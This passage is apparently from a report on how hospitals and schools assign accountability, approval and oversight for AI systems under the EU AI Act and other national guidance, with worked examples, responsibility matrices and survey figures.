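| I | Little or none | 0–25% | Assistant deputy minister | Check quality and can override; the system may decide alone |
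| II | Moderate | 26–50% | Assistant deputy minister | As at level I |
| III | High | 51–75% | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Review outputs and make the final decision |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | As at level III |

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no approval at levels I and II, so the draft added a named senior official for lower-impact systems too. Under the draft, departments would also record complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use them to correct problems. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen senior-level accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

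The score comes from 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions has its risk score cut by 15%. Suppose a benefits system scores 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at level III. With 62 points for precautions, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is level II. Under the draft rules, approval then passes from the deputy head to the assistant deputy minister, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. The same cut moves systems with risk scores between 76% and about 88% from level IV to level III, so they no longer need a minister's approval.

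Rewarding precautions makes some sense, but audit trails and consultations do not make a refused benefit less serious for the applicant. The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. Departments that do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, so a department that knows little about its system may end up with a lower level and a more junior approver. A hospital that copies the scheme should instead score unknown answers as high risk.

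Organisations could require more senior approval for riskier AI systems. A head of department could approve software that drafts appointment letters, while the executive board would have to approve software that ranks emergency patients. Executives would then find it harder to claim after an accident that they had never heard of the system.

### Four responsibilities for risk

Approval happens once or at intervals, but somebody has to manage the risk every day. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI divides this work into four responsibilities, which apply to models that could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the division and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries.

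The Code does not apply to hospitals, but they can use the same division. The right-hand column is an invented version for the head-scan software.

| Responsibility | What it involves | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the organisation manages risk | The board reads the figures every quarter and questions the executives |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risk and responding to incidents | The head of radiology decides how the department uses the software |
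| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work | The quality lead compares miss rates |
| Assurance | Checking independently that the arrangements work | An internal auditor or another hospital tests a sample |

Under this division, the responsibility matrix for the head-scan software has a weakness, because it made the head of radiology accountable both for comparing miss rates and for deciding on suspension. The head of radiology loses a useful tool if the figures look bad, and could be tempted to explain them away. The quality lead should therefore also report to somebody outside the department, such as the medical director. In a small school, the head teacher may have to both own the risk and monitor it, so the municipality would be better placed to provide assurance.

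The Code also requires companies to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. For a hospital, this would mean paying for the quality lead's hours and giving that person access to the logs.

Many companies have not yet settled these responsibilities. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 people in AI-related jobs in Ireland and the UK, mostly at technology firms. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten complained that they had to trust outside suppliers' compliance blindly. Only three mentioned AI councils or steering committees. The sample is small and includes nobody from a hospital or school.

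### Who pays the fines

The AI Act's fines fall on the deployer, which is the school or hospital and not its teachers, doctors, managers or board members. Some employees may think they could be fined, since the Act calls for a named person to oversee the system. McClune's headline, "Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you," may well be right about who does that job.

A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or, if it is a company, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a public school could be fined in one country and not in another. A fine on a public hospital also reduces the budget that pays its radiologists.

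Self-employed professionals are the main exception, because they are deployers themselves and would pay the fine personally. The position is less certain for an employee who uses a tool the employer has not approved, because the employee might then be acting under their own authority.

Seven of the people McCormack and colleagues interviewed thought that fines and orders to stop an activity helped at least somewhat, including all five who thought fines were too low or not effective enough.

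### What employees and harmed people can face or claim

Employees can still face consequences under other laws. An employer can warn or dismiss a teacher who approves marks without reading the essays. A professional regulator can restrict a doctor's licence, and serious carelessness that harms a patient can lead to criminal charges. Patients usually claim compensation from the hospital or its insurer, and many countries limit what an employer can then recover from its staff. German labour courts, for example, normally protect employees from such claims if they were only slightly careless.

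The person harmed may have trouble proving a claim against the hospital. To make this easier, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have let courts presume a link between the harm and a deployer's failure to follow the instructions or suspend a risky system. According to Bauer, the Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and no replacement has been proposed. National law therefore still determines whether a hospital must pay compensation for harm caused by poor oversight.

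The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, helps some people who have a claim against the manufacturer. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not at fault. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

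A patient injured because the head-scan software missed a bleed could use these rules if the software came onto the market after that date. The manufacturer could not reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the radiologist should have noticed the bleed, though it might try to recover part of the money from the hospital. A pupil with a wrong mark would rarely have a claim, because the directive covers harm such as injury, property damage and data loss, but not a lost university place. The hospital is normally not the manufacturer, but it could become one if it substantially modifies the software.

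### Blame and the nearest human

Frontline staff can be blamed even when they are not legally liable. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this, and Kandikatla and Radeljić apply it to clinicians. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, public attention focused more on the operators than on the design of their systems.

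Green describes a case from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green thinks the officers should have investigated better but holds the chief and the companies more responsible.

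The opposite argument is that overseers who answer for their decisions take more care. *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence* (Jauhiainen, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that reviews the literature, concludes that accountability makes people perform better, process information more thoroughly and think more about right and wrong. An experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) provides better evidence. Participants in a simulated cockpit task showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

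The two arguments are compatible, because accountability works only by making people try harder. It gives a careless radiologist a reason to look again, but doesn't help a teacher who has two minutes per essay. Holding people accountable only for wrong overrides could even make matters worse, because accepting the system's advice would then be the safe choice.

Green suggests a fair standard for discipline, in which overseers are not immune but their accountability depends on whether the system was appropriate to use and whether anyone could reasonably have done the job. By that standard, a teacher who had enough paid hours to check 60 marks but approved them in three minutes would have to answer for it. If the school had allowed no hours for checking, the head teacher would have to answer for it instead.

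### When penalties improve oversight

Even where overseers could do better, harsher penalties may not help. Economists study this with inspection games, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. Suppose a teacher can review a batch of marks carefully, which takes effort worth €20, or approve it unread. If the school catches a teacher approving a batch unread, it imposes a fine or other penalty worth €200. A teacher gains nothing by skipping the review if the head teacher checks more than 10% of batches, since 10% of €200 is €20.

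The head teacher also has to decide whether checking is worthwhile. If a check costs €30 and catching an unread batch is worth €300 to the school, it is worthwhile only when more than 10% of batches are unread. Teachers end up leaving 10% of batches unread and the head teacher ends up checking 10%, because neither side can then gain by changing.

If the school doubles the penalty to €400, the head teacher needs to check only 5% of batches to deter teachers. But teachers still skip 10%, because if they skipped fewer, the head teacher would stop checking and they could safely skip more. In general, with effort *c*, penalty *P*, cost of a check *k* and value of a catch *B*, the head teacher checks a share *c*/*P* and teachers skip a share *k*/*B*, which does not depend on the penalty.

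*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in a model where one AI system solves tasks and another audits it. Applying it to schools is only an analogy. In laboratory experiments the paper cites, higher penalties reduced inspections, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to penalties more than it predicts. Penalties on overseers may therefore help a little, but the school would do better to make checks cheaper or increase its own losses from failures. Halving the cost of a check, or doubling the value of a catch, would cut unread batches from 10% to 5%. Fines on the deployer can increase those losses, which gives leadership more reason to find bad reviews before the authority does.

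The paradox disappears if the head teacher commits to a fixed rate of checks, even when few problems turn up. If a school re-marks a random 15% of approved batches every term, skipping stays unprofitable because the expected penalty of €30 exceeds the €20 of effort saved.

Bauer's 2026 model deals with penalties that one company promises another in a contract. Suppose a teleradiology firm tells a hospital that a radiologist checks every AI reading. The hospital cannot see whether this is true, so the firm offers to pay a sum *L* if a reading turns out wrong. The payment covers the hospital's loss *v* on average only if *θL* is at least *v*, where *θ* is the probability that the hospital can prove the failure. *L* must therefore be at least 1.25 times the loss if the hospital can prove 80% of failures, and at least ten times the loss if it can prove only 10%.

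The firm must also be able to afford the promise, and a court must be willing to enforce it. If courts never award more than the actual loss, such promises are too weak whenever some failures go unproven. Failures are even harder to prove if the hospital checks the readings with AI built on the same underlying model, because the two systems will tend to make the same mistakes.

In the model, courts and markets can also limit each other. Courts allow larger payments if they see a legitimate interest to protect, and Bauer suggests that keeping human backup available could be one. But clients will pay for that backup only if they can trust the promise to provide it, and that trust depends on the courts. Bauer proves that two stable outcomes can exist, and that if enough insurance is withdrawn for long enough, a market can move into the worse one and stay there even after insurance returns. The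 proof does not show that any real market behaves this way. Bauer calibrated the figures from legal sources instead of estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised such an interest.

The model does not cover fines or discipline, but its point about proof applies to them too. If a school saves €10,000 a year by skipping reviews and an authority has a 1% chance of proving it, a fine deters the school only if it exceeds €1 million. Few regulators would fine a school that much, so raising the chance of proof, for instance by inspecting logs, is more realistic.

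A hospital can also avoid the problem of proof by contracting for the oversight itself. This limits the damage in Bauer's model too. The teleradiology contract could state how many radiologists work each night shift, let the hospital see the rota, and tie the price to the number who were there.

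## How hospitals divide the work

National bodies have begun to publish models for dividing these jobs among hospital staff. One of the most concrete comes from the Norwegian Directorate of Health. Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area, and the directorate wrote its advice to prepare hospitals for the AI Act.

### Norway's working group and AI radiologists

According to the Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Roles and responsibilities*, a hospital's management has overall responsibility for meeting the legal requirements on the quality of care. This duty comes from Norwegian regulations on management and quality improvement, so it applies whether or not the hospital uses AI. The directorate suggests that larger organisations set up an interdisciplinary group to run the AI system. The table summarises the directorate's example.

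| Area | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Daily operations | Operations manager, systems manager, IT staff | Keep the system stable and secure; coordinate updates, logs and links to other systems |
| Clinical expertise | Clinicians or experienced "super-users" | Translate clinical needs for the technical staff; train colleagues; report faults |
| Compliance and risk | Privacy, security and legal specialists | Check that the hospital follows laws and agreements |
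| Information management | Not specified | Keep the data accurate and relevant, to limit bias and drift |
| Strategic management | System owner | Ensure that the system is worth having and complies with regulations |

The group covers most of the systemic and compliance work, but nobody on the list has the explicit job of comparing this month's missed bleeds with last month's. IT staff are responsible for technical performance and clinicians report faults, so each could assume the other is counting the misses. A hospital that copies the list should add this task and assign it to a named person.

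Vestre Viken Hospital Trust, which runs hospitals west of Oslo, has appointed "AI radiologists", doctors with specific expertise in the AI system the hospital uses. They could solve part of the counting problem by collecting the whole department's confirmed misses and spotting an increase that no single colleague would notice. They could also judge whether a reported miss was reasonable.

The directorate cites the AI radiologists as its example of assigning human oversight to somebody with competence, support and authority. It does not state how many hours Vestre Viken sets aside for the work or whether these doctors may suspend the software, and the role depends on both. Even with AI radiologists in place, the other radiologists still need training, because they accept or override the output on every scan they read. An AI radiologist who uses the same software all day may also lack the critical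 distance that Baum and Laux want an overseer to have.

### Who answers for the system once it is running

The Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Involve the right expertise* (2025) contains a responsibility matrix for buying and using an AI system, with 17 roles and six phases. The table shows who is accountable in each phase and the letters for three of the roles.

| Phase | Accountable | System owner | Clinicians | AI superuser |
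|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the problem | Clinicians | C | A/R | – |
| 2. Survey the market | Project management | I | R | – |
| 3. Assess the hospital's readiness | Project management | C | R | – |
| 4. Buy the system | System owner | A | C | – |
| 5. Install and check it | Project management | I | C | C |
| 6. Operate and manage it | System manager | I | C | R |

The system owner is the hospital's business management. In the operating phase, the AI superuser, who may be an AI radiologist, shares the work with operations staff and with privacy and security specialists. The hospital consults clinicians, lawyers, ethicists and data specialists. The system manager, whom the directorate describes as the "IT supplier", is accountable for the result. Management is only informed, which the directorate defines as one-way communication.

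This is hard to reconcile with the directorate's other advice, which gives the same system owner overall responsibility for the system's compliance. An owner who only receives messages cannot ensure compliance. The conflict matters most when someone suspects a fault, because Article 26(5) requires the hospital to suspend the system, and the person accountable for operating it works in IT.

In the directorate's defence, it labels the matrix an example for a procurement process, so the last phase may only be meant to show the handover to normal operations. The hospital also keeps its legal duties whoever has the "A", so management can delegate the running of a system and still be responsible for how it delegated.

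Delegation works only if management can ask questions and take the task back. It is also unclear how far outside the hospital management has delegated the task. Norway's regional health authorities own companies that run IT for their hospitals, so the "IT supplier" is probably one of those rather than the AI's maker. Such a company can see that the software is running and has processed every scan, but not that it missed a bleed.

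The last phase would pass the usual checks on a responsibility matrix, since it has exactly one A and several Rs. The trouble is that "operate and manage" combines tasks that need different people. A hospital could keep the directorate's roles and split the phase, for example like this:

| Task | AI radiologist | System manager | Head of radiology | System owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the software running and install updates | C | A/R | I | I |
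| Compare error rates every month | R | C | I | A |
| Suspend the software after a suspected fault | C | R | A | I |
| Decide each year whether to keep it | C | C | R | A |

In this hypothetical version, the system manager is still responsible for the technical work. The error rates go to management, which is outside the department that uses the tool. Management hears about a suspension only afterwards, which is reasonable because waiting for its approval would delay the suspension.

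In the directorate's matrix, the AI superuser has no role until the hospital installs the system, after the purchase. The superuser will have to detect the system's faults, but has no formal say in whether the supplier provides usable logs. Consulting the superuser in the third and fourth phases would take little effort.

### Does the hospital need a quality management system?

The directorate also tells hospitals that the AI Act requires "providers and users" of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and cites Article 17. This is wrong for an ordinary hospital, because Article 17 places the duty on providers. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) also lists quality management among the provider's duties but not the deployer's. Article 26 requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures",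 which is a looser duty.

A hospital does need such a system if it becomes the provider, for instance by retraining the head-scan software. The rules are less clear for software that a hospital builds for its own patients. Medical device law can exempt this software from outside assessment, and without that assessment it would not normally be high-risk under Article 6. But according to *The AI Act* (2026), a commentary in a radiology journal, Article 43(3) suggests that the software might still be high-risk. The commentary recommends that hospitals meet the high-risk requirements anyway, including quality management, until the European Commission clarifies the point.

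The mistake does little harm in Norway, where national regulations already require hospitals to have a management system and the directorate suggests only extending it to AI. A hospital elsewhere that relied on the page might pay for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, believing the law requires it, although the directorate calls the standard only a useful tool.

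The directorate also overstates Article 25 in a footnote on the same page, where it warns that a hospital takes over the manufacturer's duties if it does not follow the instructions for use. A hospital that skips a required recheck breaches Article 26, but that alone does not make it the provider.

### England's clinical safety officers

England has separate standards for manufacturers of health IT systems (DCB0129) and for the organisations that deploy them, such as hospitals (DCB0160). The NHS introduced both in 2009 and issued the current versions in 2018, before most hospitals used AI. Manufacturers and deploying organisations must each appoint a clinical safety officer, who has to be a senior clinician with a current professional registration, as NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains.

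The manufacturer, with its officer, first identifies how the product could harm patients, records this in a hazard log, reduces the risks and writes a Clinical Safety Case Report. Some risks need action by the hospital, and the report lists those actions as transferred risk controls. The hospital's officer then assesses what could go wrong locally, for example because of a different workflow, untrained staff or a faulty link to the patient record. For the head-scan software, the manufacturer might transfer the task of rechecking accuracy after a change of scanner, and the hospital's officer would have to make sure someone is assigned to do it.

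Hospitals in England get more information from manufacturers than the AI Act guarantees. Medical device manufacturers usually manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971, which requires them to tell customers only about the risks that remain. In England, the manufacturer must also give the hospital the Clinical Safety Case Report, according to Shahidipour (2026) in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*.

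Shahidipour, a regulatory specialist at NHS England, explains that the standards apply to medical device software that is part of a health IT system, but not to software that stands alone or sits inside a physical device. Head-scan software that reorders the queue in the hospital's imaging system would probably be covered, but the same software on a separate workstation probably would not, even though it could miss the same bleeds.

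The standards are also less legally binding than Shahidipour and others suggest by calling them "mandatory". NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that organisations must "have regard to" the current versions. Parliament has since changed the law to "must comply" and made it possible to bind IT suppliers, but the stricter duty is likely to take effect only through revised standards. NHS England's consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026. In 11 focus groups held beforehand, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers all wanted to keep compulsory standards. They named AI governance among the main gaps and wanted stronger monitoring after installation.

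English hospitals often do not follow existing standards. In August 2026, BMJ Group publicised a study based on freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations (hospital trusts and the regional boards that plan care). These organisations used 14,848 digital technologies. Only 17% of the technologies had full safety assurance, and 70% had no documented assurance. The study covers all digital technology, so it does not show how AI systems compare with other technologies.

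The 211 organisations that answered had an average of one full-time clinical safety officer each, or about 70 technologies per officer. An officer working 220 days a year could spend about three days on each technology. The true figure is probably lower, since officers usually do the job alongside other work, and 22 organisations could not say how much time they spent on the standards.

Eleven organisations had given the role to a senior leader, such as the chief nurse or an associate medical director. The researchers point out that this puts safety on the leadership's agenda but gives the work to the people with the least time for it. They propose a professional career path for safety officers, enforcement by the health regulator, and central assessment of products combined with local risk management. Central assessment would save the most time, because 200 hospitals would not each have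 to study the same manufacturer's report. Hospitals would still have to manage local risks, since a central assessor cannot know that one of them has just changed its scanner.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health systems, technology companies and patient groups, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. This voluntary guidance covers administrative software as well as clinical tools. It asks each organisation to have a formal governance structure, which need not be a new committee, and to designate at least one person to lead its use of AI. The governing board should receive regular updates on how the organisation uses AI and with what results.

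The designated person should have technology expertise, ideally in AI. England asks for a registered clinician instead. A technologist may not recognise a dangerous recommendation, and a clinician may not notice that changed input data has made the figures unreliable. Norway's group includes both kinds of expert, though only a larger hospital can staff it.

The guidance recommends that a hospital settle who monitors a tool while it negotiates the contract, and name the responsible parties in its policies. Staff should make more frequent checks on tools that drive clinical decisions than on those that help with paperwork. Vendors may supply monitoring dashboards, but these can show missed bleeds only if somebody enters confirmed diagnoses.

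Hospitals should also report safety events confidentially to an independent organisation, which can look for patterns across many hospitals. This would help with rare faults that no single hospital sees often enough to recognise. The two bodies favour voluntary reporting partly because it avoids new regulation. In the EU, the AI Act will make reporting a suspected risk compulsory.

CHAI followed up in May 2026 with detailed playbooks, and days later the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announced that the New Jersey network was the first health network to be certified. The programme does not certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Patients can therefore learn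 from a certificate that a hospital has arrangements for overseeing AI, but not whether the head-scan software finds bleeds or whether the radiologists catch its mistakes.

Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals based in Salt Lake City, decided against a separate AI committee and wrote accountability for AI into the charter of every existing board committee, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). Cross-functional teams evaluate, approve and carry out AI projects in their own areas, and aim to decide within 30 days. This makes it hard for board members to treat AI as someone else's responsibility. But a team that runs the projects it approves has a reason to judge them favourably, so the board committees need figures from someone outside the team.

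Schneck Medical Center in Indiana has an executive AI oversight committee with links to its clinical, nursing and finance groups. It classifies every AI use as low, medium or high risk, counts anything that directly affects patient care as high, and revalidates every tool once a year.

### Who is accountable for evaluating predictive AI

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a brief by ASTP/ONC, the US government's health IT office, has the best figures on how common such arrangements are. It uses a survey sent to the chief executive of every US hospital between April and September 2024. About 51% of non-federal acute care hospitals answered, usually through the chief information officer, and the office weighted the answers to correct for differences between hospitals that did and did not reply. The brief found that 71% of hospitals used predictive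 AI, meaning software in the patient record that classifies patients or scores their risk, for example of sepsis.

Survey respondents could give several answers when asked who in the hospital or health system was accountable for evaluating the models. The percentages are shares of the 1,587 responding hospitals that used predictive AI.

| Accountable for evaluation | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
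| Committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| Clinical decision support committee or similar | 56% |
| Designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of the above | 3% |

Most of the hospitals (74%) ticked more than one answer, and the average was 2.8. ASTP/ONC compares this with banks, where operating staff, risk managers and internal auditors form three lines of defence against bad models. The comparison is generous, because the three lines in a bank do different jobs and the survey did not ask whether a hospital's committees and executives do. A hospital that ticked four answers may have divided the work carefully, or each party may be relying on the others to do it. The survey results also don't show whether one party has the final say on each model, as a responsibility matrix requires.

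The survey did not list the doctors and nurses who use the models as an answer option, so its results don't show how often they take part. It also had no question about who may switch a model off.

Hospitals that named an accountable party did not always know what that party had done. Only 3% of hospitals named nobody, but 18% of respondents did not know whether anyone had monitored the models after installation, and 21% did not know whether anyone had checked them for bias. Respondents were supposed to be the people who knew most about their hospital's IT. If the chief information officer does not know, the board probably does not either.

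Most hospitals reported some evaluation: 82% had checked at least some models for accuracy on their own data, 74% for bias, and 79% had monitored them after installation. These figures are self-reported, two years old, and exclude generative AI such as chatbots. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (July 2026) reports that fewer than 30% of health systems have a formal AI governance framework, but gives no source. The two figures can both be right, since it is much easier to report having a committee on a survey than to write down what the committee does.

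### A chest X-ray tool in southwest London

A district hospital in southwest London installed an AI system and later removed it, and its case is a rare public account of how this affected staff. Susan Shelmerdine, a London doctor, presented the case at the European Congress of Radiology in Vienna, and AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* (2026) reported it. The software flagged suspicious chest X-rays so that patients who might have cancer could get a CT scan sooner. The share of CT scans done within the national target time rose from about 20% to nearly 50%, and the average wait from abnormal X-ray to CT scan fell from about six days to three and a half.

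In 2025 the hospital withdrew the software because the funding ran out. The software had not failed, and patients' results had not got worse. AuntMinnieEurope does not name the person or committee that made the decision.

Staff noticed the software's side effects mainly after it was gone. Some younger radiologists and trainees had come to depend on it and could no longer report X-rays confidently without it. Nobody had tracked how quickly this dependence developed. Radiographers, who take the X-rays, were relieved. While the software was running, they had been explaining suspicious findings to patients and arranging urgent CT scans, which was new work they had no extra resources for.

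Real-time oversight may have worked well here, since the case contains no report of a harmful AI error that slipped through. Systemic oversight failed. The hospital could show how long patients waited, but nobody was responsible for monitoring how the software affected the radiologists' skills or the radiographers' workload. Leaders who approve a tool based only on waiting times will tend to miss these effects.

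Experiments on clinicians' reliance on AI have given hospitals a reason to watch for it. The Norwegian Directorate of Health advises management to assess changes in workload before adopting a system, plan for periods when it is unavailable, and make sure that staff keep their skills. To help trainees keep theirs, a hospital could have them report some X-rays each week before they see the AI's output, and compare their results over time.

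Dependence on a system is also a safety problem, because a department that cannot work without the system will hesitate to suspend it. Shelmerdine asked whether hospitals have any framework for withdrawing AI responsibly, with adequate notice, gradual reduction and practice to maintain skills. There is time for these steps when a contract ends as planned, but a suspected fault may require removing the software within hours, so staff have to practise working without it while it is still running.

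This case rests on a single conference presentation, a before-and-after comparison of one hospital, so other changes may explain part of the shorter waits. It still shows how budget decisions can undo an arrangement that clinicians considered successful. A hospital that names who may suspend a system for safety reasons should also name who must hear from clinicians before the hospital drops a system to save money.

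### Hospitals without AI staff

A hospital with 25 beds cannot fill the five areas in Norway's model. Leaders of small and rural American hospitals described what they do instead in the American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026), a Microsoft-sponsored discussion. At Winona Health in Minnesota, AI falls under the existing IT governance. At Iowa Specialty Hospital, the cybersecurity team does most of the oversight, and the hospital's chief executive, Amy McDaniel, saw a need to involve physicians more formally. Cybersecurity staff can judge whether a tool leaks patient data but not whether it gives bad medical advice.

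Small independent hospitals also check their tools less. In the 2024 federal survey, 38% of independent hospitals that used predictive AI had monitored most or all of their models after installation, compared with 62% of hospitals in larger systems. For accuracy checks, the figures were 41% and 76%.

Even a diligent small hospital will learn little from its own figures. Suppose it sees 25 patients a year with a bleed on a head scan, and the software's miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%. The hospital would need about 81 such patients, or more than three years, before the rise in misses reached 3 standard deviations. Ten similar hospitals that pooled their results would see that many patients in about four months, though they would also have to keep separate figures for each hospital.

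Many small hospitals therefore rely on a larger one. Iowa Specialty Hospital relies on the University of Iowa to evaluate vendors and oversee the shared records system. This gives it expertise it could not afford, but it gives two institutions authority over its tools. Aaron Grigg of Grande Ronde Hospital in Oregon, which gets its electronic records from a larger institution, said the host sometimes deploys tools without a process for consulting Grande Ronde. At other times, Grande Ronde has to wait for the host to approve a tool it wants.

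Under the AI Act, both hospitals in such an arrangement may be deployers, because the host decides to switch the tool on and the small hospital's staff use it on their own patients. The two hospitals would do best to agree in writing on how to divide the work. An invented agreement for the head-scan software follows.

| Task | Small hospital | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and test the software | Checks that it suits local patients and scanners; may refuse it | Compares products and tests them on many cases |
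| Correct wrong outputs | Doctor on duty | None |
| Count errors | Reports confirmed misses | Pools the figures and returns them, split by hospital |
| Stop using it | Named doctor or deputy, for this hospital | Named manager, for all hospitals |
| Deal with the provider | Reports suspected risks, with a copy to the host | Passes on updates and test results |

The most important line is the small hospital's right to stop the software itself. If the hospital cannot switch the software off, it needs a fallback, such as telling staff to ignore the new queue order.

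Some checks need no specialist. Grigg worries that doctors rely too much on software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, and wants to see how much of each draft they change. A doctor who signs every draft unchanged may not be reading them, and the hospital can offer training. As with override rates, the figure is only a reason to look closer, because some drafts need no changes. Note-taking software will usually not be high-risk under the AI Act, but the same check works for reports that radiologists sign.

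CHAI advises small community health centres to appoint one governance lead, form a cross-functional committee, set up a formal process for new tools, and define who can escalate a problem or override a tool. It also suggests sharing services with similar organisations. In their guidance, the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend using existing quality and patient safety structures where possible. In a very small hospital, the cross-functional committee might be a doctor, a nurse and an administrator who add AI to the agenda of their monthly safety meeting.

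Overly heavy rules can backfire by slowing approval, which Grigg warned encourages "shadow AI", tools that clinicians use without telling anyone. A hospital cannot oversee tools it does not know about. Essentia Health, a largely rural system based in Minnesota, gave staff a protected internal version of ChatGPT early on so that they would not paste patient data into outside tools. A small hospital's most useful first step is probably to list the AI tools its staff already use, which takes one person a few days of asking around.

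## How schools and universities divide the work

Responsibility for AI tools can be less clear in a public school than in a hospital. A public school may belong to a municipality or a school board, and may use software that a ministry chose. Any of these bodies could be the deployer, and the deployer has to assign the overseers.

### Which body is the deployer

The deployer is the body under whose authority people use the system, so deciding on its use counts for more than paying for it. The table applies this test to invented cases. National law on who runs schools can change the answers.

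| Arrangement | Probable deployer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry's exam agency marks a national exam with software | The agency | It decides how examiners use the marks |
| A municipality requires the schools it runs to use marking software | The municipality | It made the decision and usually employs the teachers |
| A board runs twelve schools and lets each head teacher choose | The board, if it is the legal body behind the schools | Head teachers choose on its behalf |
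| A ministry pays for licences, and independent schools decide whether to use them | Each school | The ministry pays but does not decide |
| A university buys exam-monitoring software | The university | Its faculties and examiners act for it |

Two bodies can be deployers at once, for example when a municipality requires a legally separate school that runs its own exams to use the software. They need a written agreement on who counts marking errors and who may stop the software in exam week.

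The Stockholm legal scholar Liane Colonna (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Education (AIED)*, treats the university as the deployer and its teachers as "de facto agents" who carry out its duties. By contrast, Bellas, Ooge and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in education*, use "deployer" for both a head teacher who buys a learning platform and a teacher who marks with an automated system. Their report comes from a working group of the European Digital Education Hub, a European Commission initiative, but states only its authors' views.

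Colonna's reading fits the Act better because employees normally use a system under their employer's authority. If every teacher were a deployer, each would have to keep logs, appoint an overseer and report incidents to the national authority, and could face fines that the Act directs at the institution.

### When a teacher starts using a tool alone

According to *High-risk AI*, Utrecht University's page of rules for its staff, the AI Act does not cover a teacher who tries out an AI tool purely for private experience. The Act applies once the tool becomes part of the teacher's work. Drafting a lesson plan with a chatbot is professional use, but Bellas and colleagues consider it low-risk or risk-free if the tool processes no student data, because the teacher decides whether to use the plan. Lesson planning is also not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

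Marking final essays with a chatbot is a listed high-risk use. If the head teacher knows about it and lets it continue, the school is probably the deployer. If the school has forbidden it, the teacher may be acting under their own authority, and may also become the provider by changing the chatbot's purpose.

In both cases the school issues the grade in its own name and has to be able to correct it, so it must find out which essays the chatbot marked. Teachers who expect punishment will probably not report this. A school could promise not to discipline anyone who reports it promptly, and then have another teacher re-mark the essays.

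### Oversight as a safeguard, teaching as a profession

The AI Act and education law give teachers different roles, and Colonna argues that lawmakers have not reconciled them. Under the AI Act, oversight protects students' rights against a faulty system.

Education law and professional standards start from the teacher's own judgement. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects academic freedom, which Colonna takes to include a teacher's choice of methods and tools. A 1997 UNESCO recommendation says that university staff should be able to help develop the curriculum and teach without coercion.

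According to Colonna, the two roles conflict in everyday work. The Act makes the university responsible, but its teachers have to learn the system, check its input and report its faults. They spend time on checking and lose the insight into students' thinking that they get from marking by hand. A university might also satisfy the Act with periodic checks for bias, without judging any particular essay.

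The system can influence its overseers too. A lecturer who reviews hundreds of marks that favour one essay structure may start to teach that structure, and will then be less likely to notice what the system undervalues. If a biased grade harms a student, Colonna expects people to blame the teacher before the managers who chose the system, making teachers another "crumple zone".

This account identifies real burdens, but it assumes that teachers and academic administrators will do the oversight and doesn't separate their jobs. Article 26 lets the university choose its overseers, so it could give the statistical work to an examinations officer instead of lecturers.

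The Act also gives some support to professional judgement. An overseer must have the authority to disregard the system's output. Article 26 leaves other legal duties in place, so a national rule that examiners decide grades still applies.

Colonna's analysis covers only higher education, and schoolteachers often have less legal freedom to choose their methods than university teachers. The analysis is based on legal texts, not on observations of teachers at work. Colonna suggests creating codes of conduct for the education sector, giving teachers and students a say in the rules, and matching oversight duties to what institutions can manage.

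### When an institution prescribes the grade

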